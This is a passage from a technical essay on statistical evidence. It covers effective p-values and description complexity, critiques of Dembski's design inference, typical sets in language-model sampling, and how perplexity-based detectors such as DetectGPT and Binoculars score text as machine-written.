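The corrections remove more than ten of the 17 orders of magnitude. The remaining probability is still small for a single poem, but someone who searched 10,000 poems would have about a 0.4% chance of finding such a name by accident.

The first two corrections are another way to compute an effective p-value. It takes about 23 bits to specify one of ten million combinations of name and reading, and we multiplied by roughly 2²³. The count also depends on what we knew before looking. If the poem's title is "To William Blake", the natural candidates shrink from a million names to perhaps ten, and the final figure falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹². For this reason, Shen recommends conditional complexity, which counts only the bits a description needs given all the information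 available before the observation.

Short names are more likely to appear by chance. Suppose there are 500 four-letter names, such as ANNA. In a 12-line poem, each can start on any of nine lines and read downwards, or on any of nine and read upwards. With the same allowance for common letters, the expected number of accidental names is about 0.3 per poem, so roughly one poem in four would contain at least one, and a reader who looks for hidden names will find many.

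At the other extreme, the correction hardly matters when a simple pattern runs through a long text. In 1939 Ernest Vincent Wright published *Gadsby*, a novel of over 50,000 words without the letter E, which makes up about 13% of the letters in English. If we assume only four letters a word and treat the letters as independent, the probability of avoiding E by chance is around 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying by 26 to allow for the other letters Wright might have avoided barely changes this.

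A long acrostic is good evidence that somebody or something arranged the initials, but it does little to identify who or what did. A person could have written it, a language model could have written it on request, or either could have copied the poem, acrostic included, from someone else.

### The description language

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but any description we find puts an upper limit on it. If a shorter description exists, our effective p-value was too high, which only makes us more cautious than necessary.

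The dependence on a programming language is a more serious problem. Switching from one general-purpose language to another provably changes complexities by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program in one language that can run programs written in the other. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Hundreds of bits are negligible next to the complexity of *War and Peace*, but every 10 bits change the effective p-value by a factor of about 1,000. The improbability of the Blake acrostic is only 56 bits, and that of the election digits is 50, so the gambler loses money if the pattern in the election digits takes more than 50 bits to program.

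Levin wanted to reduce the arbitrariness to tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues estimate the constants for practical programming languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with early compilers that fitted into a few kilobytes. They see no practical hope of using any particular complexity function as a formal standard of statistical proof in court.

Gurevich and Passmore describe each case in its own small logical language rather than in a universal programming language. A universal language contains no information about John's marriage, so Donna's win would probably be no simpler to describe in it than a stranger's. The language for the lottery has a name for John, a term for his close relatives and another for his close friends. The complexity of an event is the number of symbols in the shortest formula that picks it out, and no formula in this language can pick out the dentist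 from Macon.

Gurevich and Passmore want the language for describing outcomes to be frugal, because in a rich one every lottery winner would have a short description. Somebody therefore has to decide what is relevant, and will leave out connections such as the lottery organizer's secret lover. The analyst also has to choose the threshold and the event, and decide how short a description must be. Gurevich and Passmore call this the "annoying freedom" and think theorists can't remove it, but they expect trial and error, historical records and standardization to reduce it.

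Bauwens and colleagues suggest that language models might now help. A model's probability for the description of the pattern, not for the poem itself, could stand in for 2^−C(A). If "the initials spell William Blake" had a surprisal of 30 bits (a made-up figure), the effective p-value would be 2³⁰ × 26⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸. Because people's writing makes up so much of the training data, a famous name would have a lower surprisal than an obscure one, as it should. A published prediction of the pattern ought to lower the surprisal further.

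Bauwens and colleagues point out that we would first have to agree on a model and its training data, but they call the idea science fiction and don't pursue it. The prompt would matter at least as much. If it contained the poem, the description might have almost no length, and the correction for finding the pattern after the fact would disappear. Anyone who could choose the model and prompt after seeing the poem would regain the freedom that the correction was meant to remove.

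### Dembski's design inference

William Dembski's *The Design Inference* (1998) is the best-known attempt to build a general method on specification. Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher in the intelligent design movement, which holds that a designer produced some features of living things. He looks for outcomes that are both improbable and specified. His *Another Way to Detect Design* (Metanexus) gives examples from writing: a long string of random letters is improbable but not specified, the word "the" is specified but not improbable, and a Shakespeare sonnet is both.

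The method is a filter, which Fitelson, Stephens and Sober summarize in *How Not to Detect Design*. It considers regularity, chance and design, in that order, as explanations of an outcome. If the outcome has a high probability, we accept regularity. If it doesn't, and it is either unspecified or not improbable enough, we accept chance. Otherwise, we accept design.

Dembski had a good reason to go beyond Fisher, who required researchers to fix the pattern in advance. In *Another Way to Detect Design?*, his reply to the review, Dembski argues that some patterns are legitimate even though people discover them afterwards. He gives the example of codebreakers, who find the key to a cipher after they intercept the message. Once the key turns the message into readable text, nobody doubts that the message is real. Shen, Gurevich and Passmore would agree that such patterns can be legitimate.

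Dembski's 1998 conditions for a legitimate pattern were too weak. He required that a person be able to formulate the pattern from background knowledge, and that this knowledge not change the outcome's probability under the chance hypothesis. Fitelson and colleagues object that people can meet the first requirement by writing out descriptions of every possible outcome until one fits. The requirement also depends on the language they use, and it does not correct for the number of patterns they tried.

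In 2005 Dembski published a formula for deciding whether a pattern counts as a specification. It multiplies the probability of the pattern by the number of patterns at least as simple, and then by 10¹²⁰ to allow for all the opportunities in the history of the universe. The pattern counts as a specification only if the product is below one half. Apart from the factor of 10¹²⁰, this is nearly the same correction as the effective p-value.

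### Can anyone infer design by elimination?

Ruling out chance and inferring design are separate steps. Fitelson and colleagues object that Dembski asks how probable the outcome is under chance but never how probable it is under design. The comparison is easy in Caputo's case, because we would expect a clerk who favored the Democrats to put them first nearly every time. Fitelson and colleagues also doubt that any general procedure can rule out every chance hypothesis at once, including those nobody has thought of. Dembski (2005) described the charge that design inferences should be comparative as the most influential criticism of his method.

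Dembski's reply contains a serious counterargument. The exact sequence of Caputo's draws has a probability of 1 in 2 trillion, but so does every other sequence of the same length. The court was interested in a larger event, any result at least as lopsided as this one. Dembski says that people who compare likelihoods also use such events, but have no explanation of how they choose them.

Comparing two hypotheses doesn't always require placing the observed outcome in a larger event. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that Caputo's draws favored one party with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally credible. Averaged over those values, the exact sequence of draws has a probability of 1 in 1,722, about 1.3 billion times its probability under fair draws. This calculation uses only the exact sequence. Dembski's question still applies to the choice of rival,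 since people could invent one to suit the data. In this case, Caputo's job and party were reasons to consider the rival before anybody looked at the draws.

The second part of the reply has a better example. Somebody draws 1,000 balls from one of two urns, putting each ball back before the next draw, and all of them are white. One urn is half white and the other is 70% white. The result has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the first urn and 10⁻¹⁵⁵ for the second, so the likelihood ratio enormously favors the second. Dembski rightly says we should conclude that nobody drew at random from either urn, which the likelihood ratio can't show because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

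But we can't infer this from the low probability alone either, since a specific sequence of 700 white and 300 black balls, a typical mixture, has an even lower probability under the second urn, about 10⁻²⁶⁵. Drawing 1,000 white balls is suspicious because the pattern is simple and we can easily imagine a third explanation, such as a hidden urn with only white balls. Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that evidence is essentially comparative, and the example is compatible with that view as long as we can add rival hypotheses.

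In the third part of the reply, Dembski answers the complaint about elimination by saying that a design inference excludes only the chance hypotheses relevant to the inquiry. For a combination lock, nobody needs to consider a chance process that happens to favor the right combination. That is reasonable. He also admits that an investigator who misses a crucial chance hypothesis will reach a mistaken conclusion, and describes this as the ordinary risk of empirical work. But the risk is much smaller for a lock than for the origin of a species, and the small probability doesn't show whether the list of chance hypotheses is complete.

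Dembski also argues that we don't need to predict what a designer would do, because archaeologists recognize tools whose purpose they don't know. But archaeologists know a good deal about how people work stone.

### Order without a designer

Devine would replace Dembski's measure with randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which an outcome can be compressed. We reject randomness at level m, in a test of the kind that the mathematician Per Martin-Löf devised, if the deficiency is more than m bits, and at most a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of all outcomes qualify. This measure can distinguish equally probable outcomes, such as a run of 200 heads and a particular sequence of 180 heads and 20 tails under fair tossing. Recording where the 20 tails fell takes about 90 bits, so the mixed sequence has a deficiency of only about 100 bits, compared with 192 for the run.

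Devine mainly objects to the order of the steps. Dembski's filter removes natural regularities first and chance second, so it attributes to design anything orderly that we can't yet explain. Devine would rule out chance first. Most things in nature are far from random, so almost everything passes that stage, and the main task is then to compare natural laws with design as explanations.

Suppose every line of the poem begins with "And", so that the initials are AAAAAAAAAAAA. If letters are uniform and independent, this string has the same probability as WILLIAM BLAKE, and it is a simpler pattern. We can confidently reject the hypothesis of uniform, independent letters, but the pattern comes from a refrain, and nobody hid anything in the initials.

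The biologist Joe Felsenstein has made a related objection for years. In *Does CSI enable us to detect Design?* (2013), he wrote that Dembski's inference had failed because the theorem it needed did not exist. Dembski responded that such criticisms "don't hold water". Felsenstein later argued, in *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* on The Panda's Thumb, that the 2005 version is circular. Its chance hypothesis includes natural selection, so one must show that evolution was very unlikely to produce a feature of an organism before calling that feature a specification, and the label then adds nothing. Winston Ewert, Dembski's co-author, had conceded in 2014 that using the concept to establish the improbability of evolution is "deeply fallacious".

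In the revised edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), Dembski and Ewert adopt algorithmic specified complexity, which compares the length of a string with the length of a shorter description of it. This measure is close to randomness deficiency. Dembski calls specified complexity "a bona fide information measure" in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, and the mathematics behind the measure is respectable.

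In his second review, *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* on The Panda's Thumb, Felsenstein asks what the strings represent in biology and which distribution is supposed to make a large difference improbable. He adds that the book computes the probability of one exact sequence, rather than a tail probability such as a p-value. A bound derived by Gács answers this last point. If the descriptions are programs for a fixed machine, the probability of a deficiency greater than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the distribution. But the bound covers only the distribution used in the calculation. If that distribution assembles proteins from amino acids at random, a large deficiency is evidence against random assembly but not against natural selection.

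Whether the descriptions are programs is disputed. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026) discusses a paper by the philosopher Cosgrove, who objects that a mere description cannot compute anything.

### Rejecting one hypothesis at a time

One can accept the point about specification without accepting Dembski's filter. Gurevich and Passmore came across his books late in their work and at first thought that he "ate our lunch", but then decided that the two approaches were very different. Theirs requires a definite trial with a known set of outcomes and a stated family of probability distributions, and it can discredit only those distributions. Dembski wants to rule out any chance whatsoever, which they consider hopeless in cases as vague as the emergence of life, where nobody can say when the trial began or what else could have happened.

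Investigating a text often requires only the narrower conclusion. In one of Dembski's examples, a teacher receives two nearly identical essays. Dembski treats independent work as the chance hypothesis and plagiarism as design. Fitelson and colleagues find this puzzling, since intelligent students wrote the essays either way. Dembski answers that people's actions can also follow a well-defined probability distribution, and that we can tell from context when they do. On that understanding, "chance" is just a name for the process being tested, and rejecting it leaves several possibilities open, such as one student copying from the other or both copying from a third person.

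We have to compare the remaining explanations to choose among them. This is easy for the Blake acrostic, because poets are known to write acrostics. If one 12-line poem in 10,000 contains a deliberate name of that length, then deliberate names are more than 200 times as common as accidental ones, whose corrected probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷. Gurevich and Passmore offer no such comparison in the jury case. They say they do not know who broke the rules, or whether it was one person or several, and they claim only to have discredited the hypothesis that every possible pool of 50 was equally probable.

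## The difference between a likely text and a typical one

To reject the hypothesis that a certain model wrote a text, we need to know what that model's texts look like. Long samples from the model almost never resemble its most probable text, because the texts that do are too few to have much combined probability.

### A coin with 60% heads

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we toss it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A given sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller. Yet we will never see 100 heads in practice, while results near 60 heads are routine, because there are so many more sequences of that kind:

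| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |

Yoshida (2023) points out in *Making the Most of your Model* that the number of heads will be between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

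The entropy of a random process, written H, is its average surprisal. It is measured here in bits, which use logarithms to base 2 (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32 bits, so the entropy of a toss is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits.

The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy. For n tosses and a small margin ε, a sequence x is typical if

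| surprisal(x) / n − H | < ε

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, so its entropy is 0.97 bits per toss. With 100 tosses and a margin of 0.06 bits, the typical sequences are exactly those with 50 to 70 heads. The sequence of 100 heads averages 0.74 bits per toss, so it is not typical.

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that a long enough sample almost certainly falls in the typical set, however small the margin. It follows from the law of large numbers, since the average of many independent surprisals is likely to be close to its expected value. With 10,000 tosses instead of 100, a margin of about 0.006 bits includes 97% of samples. Each typical sequence has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿᴴ, so there are roughly 2ⁿᴴ of them. For 10,000 tosses, that is around 2⁹⁷¹⁰ sequences, which are a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ones but have nearly all of the probability.

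### From tosses to tokens

A language model's next-token distribution changes at every step, so the argument for independent tosses doesn't carry over directly. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2022) describes the standard extension. It assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that the next word depends on the words before it but not on its position in the text. It also assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole process. Under these assumptions, the entropy per token approaches a fixed value as the text grows. This value is the entropy rate, and it replaces H. But a model that can end its text is not ergodic, because nothing else can follow the ending.

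*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves an equipartition result for perplexity that needs neither assumption. It compares a text's average surprisal, ℓ, with the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text, h, instead of with one fixed entropy. If the model sampled the text, ℓ and h will almost certainly be close once the text is long enough.

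The proof works because a sampled token's surprisal equals the entropy of its distribution on average, whatever came before. The deviations are therefore uncorrelated, and tend to cancel over a long text. If the variance of a token's surprisal is never more than v, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(|ℓ − h| > ε) ≤ v / (nε²)

For example, with a standard deviation of 2 bits per token (v = 4), the average over a sample of 1,000 tokens has at most a 4.4% chance of deviating from its expected value by more than 0.3 bits per token. The true chance is usually much lower.

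A text is under-typical if ℓ is well above h, and over-typical if ℓ is well below it. Mudireddy and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two tokens, which we can call A and B, and repeats the previous token 90% of the time. Its entropy is 0.47 bits at every step. If the prompt is A, some possible texts are:

| Text | Average surprisal (bits) | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAA… | 0.15 | Over-typical |
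| Random switches at about one step in ten | 0.47 | Typical |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1.74 | Under-typical |
| BABABA… | 3.32 | Under-typical |

The most probable text is a single token repeated forever, although the model would almost never write a long text of that kind.

### The most probable text

Real language models have a similar problem. Their single most probable output, called the mode, is often useless. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found the exact modes of several models with a search that discards any partial text already less probable than the best complete one. For LLaMA-7B, which was not trained as an assistant, the mode was an empty response for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Many of its other modes repeated the prompt. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the mode was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts.

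An empty output can be the mode, the single most likely output, and still be rare. In a translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but the empty output was the mode more often. Longer sentences have more acceptable translations, so each translation gets a smaller share of the probability and can end up less likely than the empty output.

This can happen even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each bad output will be more probable than any good abstract if that fraction is above 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. With one bad example in a trillion, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad, yet we would see a bad output only once in a trillion samples.

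A typical text can also be worse than the mode. In another of their examples, every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of containing a spelling error. Samples average ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable stories have no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. A typical text is usual for the process that produced it, and that process may make many mistakes.

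### The probability-quality paradox

People usually prefer sampled stories to stories a program finds by searching for high-probability text. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with too little surprisal is dull, and text with too much is hard to follow.

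They tested this on summaries and on stories by GPT-2, using several decoding methods and asking people to rate the results. They estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories had surprisals clustered around that entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to have much lower surprisals. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy also had significantly higher average ratings. This supports the hypothesis, but some of the decoding methods sought high-probability text, so low-surprisal texts may have been rated poorly partly because of other faults of those methods, such as repetition.

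Meister and colleagues then turned the idea into a decoding method, locally typical sampling. At each step, it ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the next-token distribution. It keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, then samples from those. In the earlier example of four words that might follow "I really like", the entropy is 1.72 bits, and "music", at 1.74 bits, is the closest. With a threshold of 0.2, the method would always choose "music", even though "chocolate" is more probable.

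Keeping every token's surprisal close to the local entropy doesn't make the whole text typical. For the biased coin, heads has a surprisal closer to the entropy than tails does. Locally typical sampling with any threshold up to 0.6 would therefore produce only heads, the sequence we started with, which is too probable to be typical.

In practice, locally typical sampling did about as well as top-k and nucleus sampling. Its stories from a larger GPT-2 model averaged 4.15 and 4.13 in human ratings at two thresholds, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other two methods and 4.12 for stories written by people. The standard errors were 0.02, so these differences are too small to show that one method is better. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k sampling, but no less than nucleus sampling at its better setting.

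Later work complicates the claim that very probable text is inherently dull. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each length, up to 12 tokens, in a translation model and a story model. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, nearly all of these outputs were fluent. The relationship between probability and quality also depends on the task. Yoshida and colleagues cite research by Wiher and colleagues in which more probable translations and summaries tended to be better and more probable stories worse. The hypothesis therefore seems to fit open-ended writing best.

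### Testing whether a model sampled a text

Typicality is more useful than likelihood for testing whether a given model sampled a text. The test has to be two-sided because the text may be too predictable as well as too surprising. If the entropy rate h is 3 bits per token and the standard deviation of surprisal per token is 2 bits, the average surprisal of a 1,000-token sample should nearly always be within about 0.2 bits of 3. An average of 2.7 is as much evidence against sampling as an average of 3.3.

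Mudireddy and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The models' own texts stayed within two standard deviations of h, even when they were repetitive or ungrammatical. For Llama, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT were several standard deviations above h, which made them clearly under-typical.

Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were over-typical. Llama gave the tokens of the *Alice* excerpt probabilities of around 99%, which Mudireddy and colleagues take as a sign of memorization. Even at 99% per token, random sampling would reproduce a 1,000-token excerpt only about once in 23,000 attempts.

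To detect machine-written text, however, Mudireddy and colleagues suggest a one-sided rule that attributes a text to the model if ℓ is less than three standard deviations above h. This rule would attribute the *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt to Llama. A two-sided test would correctly reject the hypothesis that Llama sampled the excerpt, although greedy decoding might still reproduce it.

The result therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Suppose we sample every token from the four-word distribution above at temperature 0.5, then score the text at temperature 1. Its average surprisal will be about 1.47 bits, below the entropy of 1.72 bits. After 300 tokens, that gap will be nearly six standard deviations, even though the same model wrote the text. An unusually predictable text may come from a lower temperature rather than from memorization.

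Top-k sampling creates another difficulty because it can never produce a text containing a token outside the k most probable. When a text from another source contained such a token, Mudireddy and colleagues replaced the least probable token in the top-k list with it so that they could still calculate a score.

### Different texts with the same score

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. For the two-token model, a text that switches exactly every tenth token has the same average surprisal as one with random switches at the same rate. It therefore passes the test, although its regularity is a strong reason to doubt that it was a random sample. To detect it, we would also need to test for that pattern and correct for the other patterns we might have noticed.

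A text by another author can pass for the same reason. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a model's typical set is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts. If other authors chose uniformly among grammatical texts, their texts would rarely pass. But people and other models also favor sensible continuations, so their texts may fall in the typical set much more often. Mudireddy and colleagues leave open how much the typical sets of different models overlap.

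To judge how strongly passing a typicality test points to a model, we also have to measure how often texts from other possible sources pass. If 95% of the model's samples pass and so do 50% of comparable human texts, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in favor of the model. The next section explains how detectors use related scores.

### When unfamiliar images look likely

Researchers met the same problem in anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike a model's training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the obvious method, flagging inputs with a low likelihood, can fail badly. They trained an image model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

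Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 pictures. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical gap makes a house number picture about 10⁹⁹⁴ times more likely. Yet the model's samples never looked like house numbers. Two other kinds of image model also gave house numbers higher likelihoods, but a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

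*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a two-sided test, which flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is too far above or below that of the training images. The margin is set using separate held-out images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

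The test failed when they trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Glow assigned pictures of animals and vehicles almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces. As a group, these pictures were even closer to the expected average than the faces were, so no threshold could reliably reject them without also rejecting faces. Other kinds of model showed less overlap on the same data, so the test's success also depends on the choice of model.

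### Does the representation matter?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood and typicality tests can fail even with a perfect model. For continuous data, a likelihood is a probability density, or probability per unit of volume. Stretching one region of the space lowers the density there without changing the probability of any event. A suitable reversible change of coordinates can give every image the same density, so every image passes both tests. Another such change can swap the densities of an ordinary image and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

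They assume as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a reversible change of representation should not affect which images count as anomalies. According to the machine-learning site TransferLab, reviewers for a 2020 conference rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle.

The objection applies only partly to text. A text has a probability rather than a density, so writing it in a reversible cipher doesn't change its total surprisal, but it can change the average surprisal per symbol. An ideal compression program for a given model would encode each text in about as many binary digits as its surprisal in bits. Every text would then average about one bit per digit, so a typicality test based on that average would be useless.

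Which outcome is most probable also depends on what we count as one outcome. If we record only the number of heads in 100 tosses of the biased coin, the most probable outcome is 60 heads, even though the most probable exact sequence is 100 heads. For text, Le Lan and Dinh point to similar choices in how we divide it into tokens and whether we treat different forms of a word as the same.

They see more promise in comparing the densities that two distributions assign to the same input. A reversible change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But somebody still has to specify the second distribution.

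## How perplexity-based detectors score a text

Determining whether a person or a language model wrote a text requires comparing the text's probability under the model with its probability under the distribution of human writing, which nobody has. Perplexity-based detectors score the text with a language model and substitute something else for the missing human probability. They differ mainly in what they substitute.

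### The ideal test

If we knew both probabilities, the best detector would flag a text x whenever this likelihood ratio was above a threshold:

Λ(x) = P(x | machine) / P(x | human)

The best test for machine-written text uses the ratio of the text's probability under the model to its probability under the true human distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more machine-written texts. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) interprets many existing detectors as approximations of this ratio. It also shows that the ideal test can beat guessing by at most √(D/8), where D is how much more surprisal human texts have on average under the model than under the true human distribution. No test can beat guessing by more than one half, so this limit only matters when D is below 2 nats for a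 whole text. If a model wrote exactly as people do, D would be zero and no test could beat guessing.

To compute the numerator, an outsider who doesn't know the model, settings and prompt would have to average over every candidate:

P(x | machine) = Σ w(m, c) × Pₘ(x | c)

Here m is a model and its settings, c is a prompt, and w(m, c) is how likely that combination was beforehand. Nobody can list all possible prompts, and some companies don't let outsiders compute Pₘ.

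The denominator is a similar average over human writers and their circumstances. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) points out that human texts also have a context, such as the writer's background, task and register, and that a detector can't recover the context of either human or model-generated text.

Taking the logarithm of Λ and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives a difference between two average surprisals:

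ln Λ(x) / n = ℓ(human) − ℓ(machine)

Most detectors estimate ℓ(machine) with a reference model and an empty prompt, then substitute something for ℓ(human).

### Raw perplexity and GLTR

The simplest detector flags a text if its average surprisal under the reference model is below a fixed threshold. This amounts to replacing ℓ(human) with a constant, even though the predictability of human writing varies by subject and genre. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of continuing "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6", which has a very low perplexity whoever writes it.

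In *GLTR* (2019), Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush presented a tool that shows how predictable each word of a text is. At every position, it computes three quantities from the reference model's next-token distribution p:

- the probability of the word that appears, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁);
- the rank of that word when the whole vocabulary is sorted by probability;
- the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over all words w in the vocabulary.

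In the earlier "I really like" example, "music" has a rank of 2. The probability and the rank show whether the writer keeps to the words the model predicts as most likely. The entropy shows whether the preceding text fits patterns the model has learned well enough to put most of the probability on a few next words.

GLTR colors a word green if it ranks in the model's top 10 predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. A reader then judges whether the text has as much red and purple as human writing should, so the comparison depends on the reader's expectations of human writing. Gehrmann and colleagues assume that generated text consists mostly of high-ranked words, because that is how programs produce fluent text, while people use lower-ranked words more often. In their samples, people used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the programs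 did. With the colors, 35 students' accuracy at distinguishing real and generated texts rose from 54% to 72%.

Using ranks instead of probabilities partly corrects for a text's subject. In an open-ended sentence, the most probable word may have a probability of only 5%, but its rank is still 1. However, Gehrmann and colleagues warned that the tool would give different results for a text written from a hidden seed text, now called a prompt.

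### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself. T5, a model that fills in blanks, replaces random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words. It makes around 100 such rewrites, and the reference model p scores them all:

d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(rewrite)

DetectGPT subtracts the average log-probability of a passage's rewrites from the passage's own log-probability, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities. If a passage has a log-probability of −700 and its rewrites average −720 with a standard deviation of 10, its score is 2.

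Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting a machine's text usually makes it less probable, while rewriting a person's text may make it more or less probable. They describe this as curvature, meaning that machine text should lie near a peak in log-probability, where any small change lowers it.

The rewrites replace the human term. According to Koike and colleagues, this might work because paraphrases have roughly the same meaning, so averaging over them removes the model's preference for a particular wording. The method assumes that the model's preferences among paraphrases are stronger than people's. It also handles some unusual subjects, because the rewrites keep most of the odd words and their surprisal largely cancels.

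A long random sample is not at a peak of the model's probability, as the biased coin showed. DetectGPT only requires T5's replacements to be less probable, on average, than the machine-generated words they replace. Whether they are depends on T5 as well as on the text's author. If T5 always filled the blanks with the reference model's most probable words, rewriting would raise the probability of almost any text.

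### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT is slow because the reference model has to score every rewrite separately. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) draws alternatives for each token independently, keeping the original text before it. The model's predictions for the original text already include the probabilities of all these alternatives, so the model needs to read the text only once. This made detection about 340 times faster.

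If one model both proposes and scores the alternatives, the result is

d(x) = n(h − ℓ) / σ

where ℓ is the text's average surprisal, h is the average entropy of the next-token distributions, and σ is the standard deviation of the alternatives' total surprisal. Bao and colleagues call this the conditional probability curvature. It uses the same difference between ℓ and h as the test for a typical text, but it flags only texts that are too predictable.

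This method replaces the human term with the model's own alternatives. Bao and colleagues argue that a model favors common choices because it learns the collective habits of many writers, while an individual writes from meanings and intentions and has no such bias. In their experiments, machine texts usually scored around 3 and human texts close to 0.

A plain sample should also score 0 on average if the model that wrote it scores it with the same context. A score of 3 therefore suggests top-k sampling, a low temperature or something else that makes text more predictable. A detector with a threshold between 0 and 3 would tend to classify a plain sample as human.

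### The capybara problem and Binoculars

Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. It wrote about Dr. Capy Cosmos, who studies black holes. The response is fairly predictable given the request, but a detector scores the response alone, and without the request a capybara doing astrophysics is surprising. Falcon, an open model, gave the text a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts. A detector based on raw perplexity would therefore attribute it to a person. DetectGPT also misclassified the text, scoring it 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17.

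Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Their detector, Binoculars, tries to solve it by dividing the text's average surprisal by a baseline, k:

B(x) = ℓ / k, where k = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ln p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The model p, which also computes ℓ, is a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions, and q is the base version. The baseline k is the average surprisal p would assign if q had chosen the token at each position. Its exponential is the cross-perplexity. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-generated if B is below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, so its baseline was about 3.0.

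The method assumes that the two models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Koike and colleagues classify k as a substitute for the human distribution, although it comes entirely from machines. As a result, random tokens had an average score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing, so Binoculars rates them as more human than anything people normally write. The ideal ratio would also account for how rarely people write random tokens.

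Binoculars can't fully remove the prompt's effect either. When "capybara" first appears, both models give it a low probability, so it adds a lot to ℓ but little to k. The baseline corrects for more of the prompt's effect afterwards, when both models have the word in their context and can adjust their predictions.

### When the scores disagree

A made-up example shows what normalization changes. A person writes a 100-token recipe and a machine writes a 100-token story. At every position in the recipe, the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the person uses the more probable token 80% of the time. At every position in the story, the model gives one token a probability of 0.2 and eight others 0.1 each, and the machine always uses the most probable token.

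| | Recipe (person) | Story (machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal, ℓ | 0.54 nats | 1.61 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Average entropy, h | 0.33 nats | 2.16 nats |
| ℓ / h | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT score | −3.3 | 20 |

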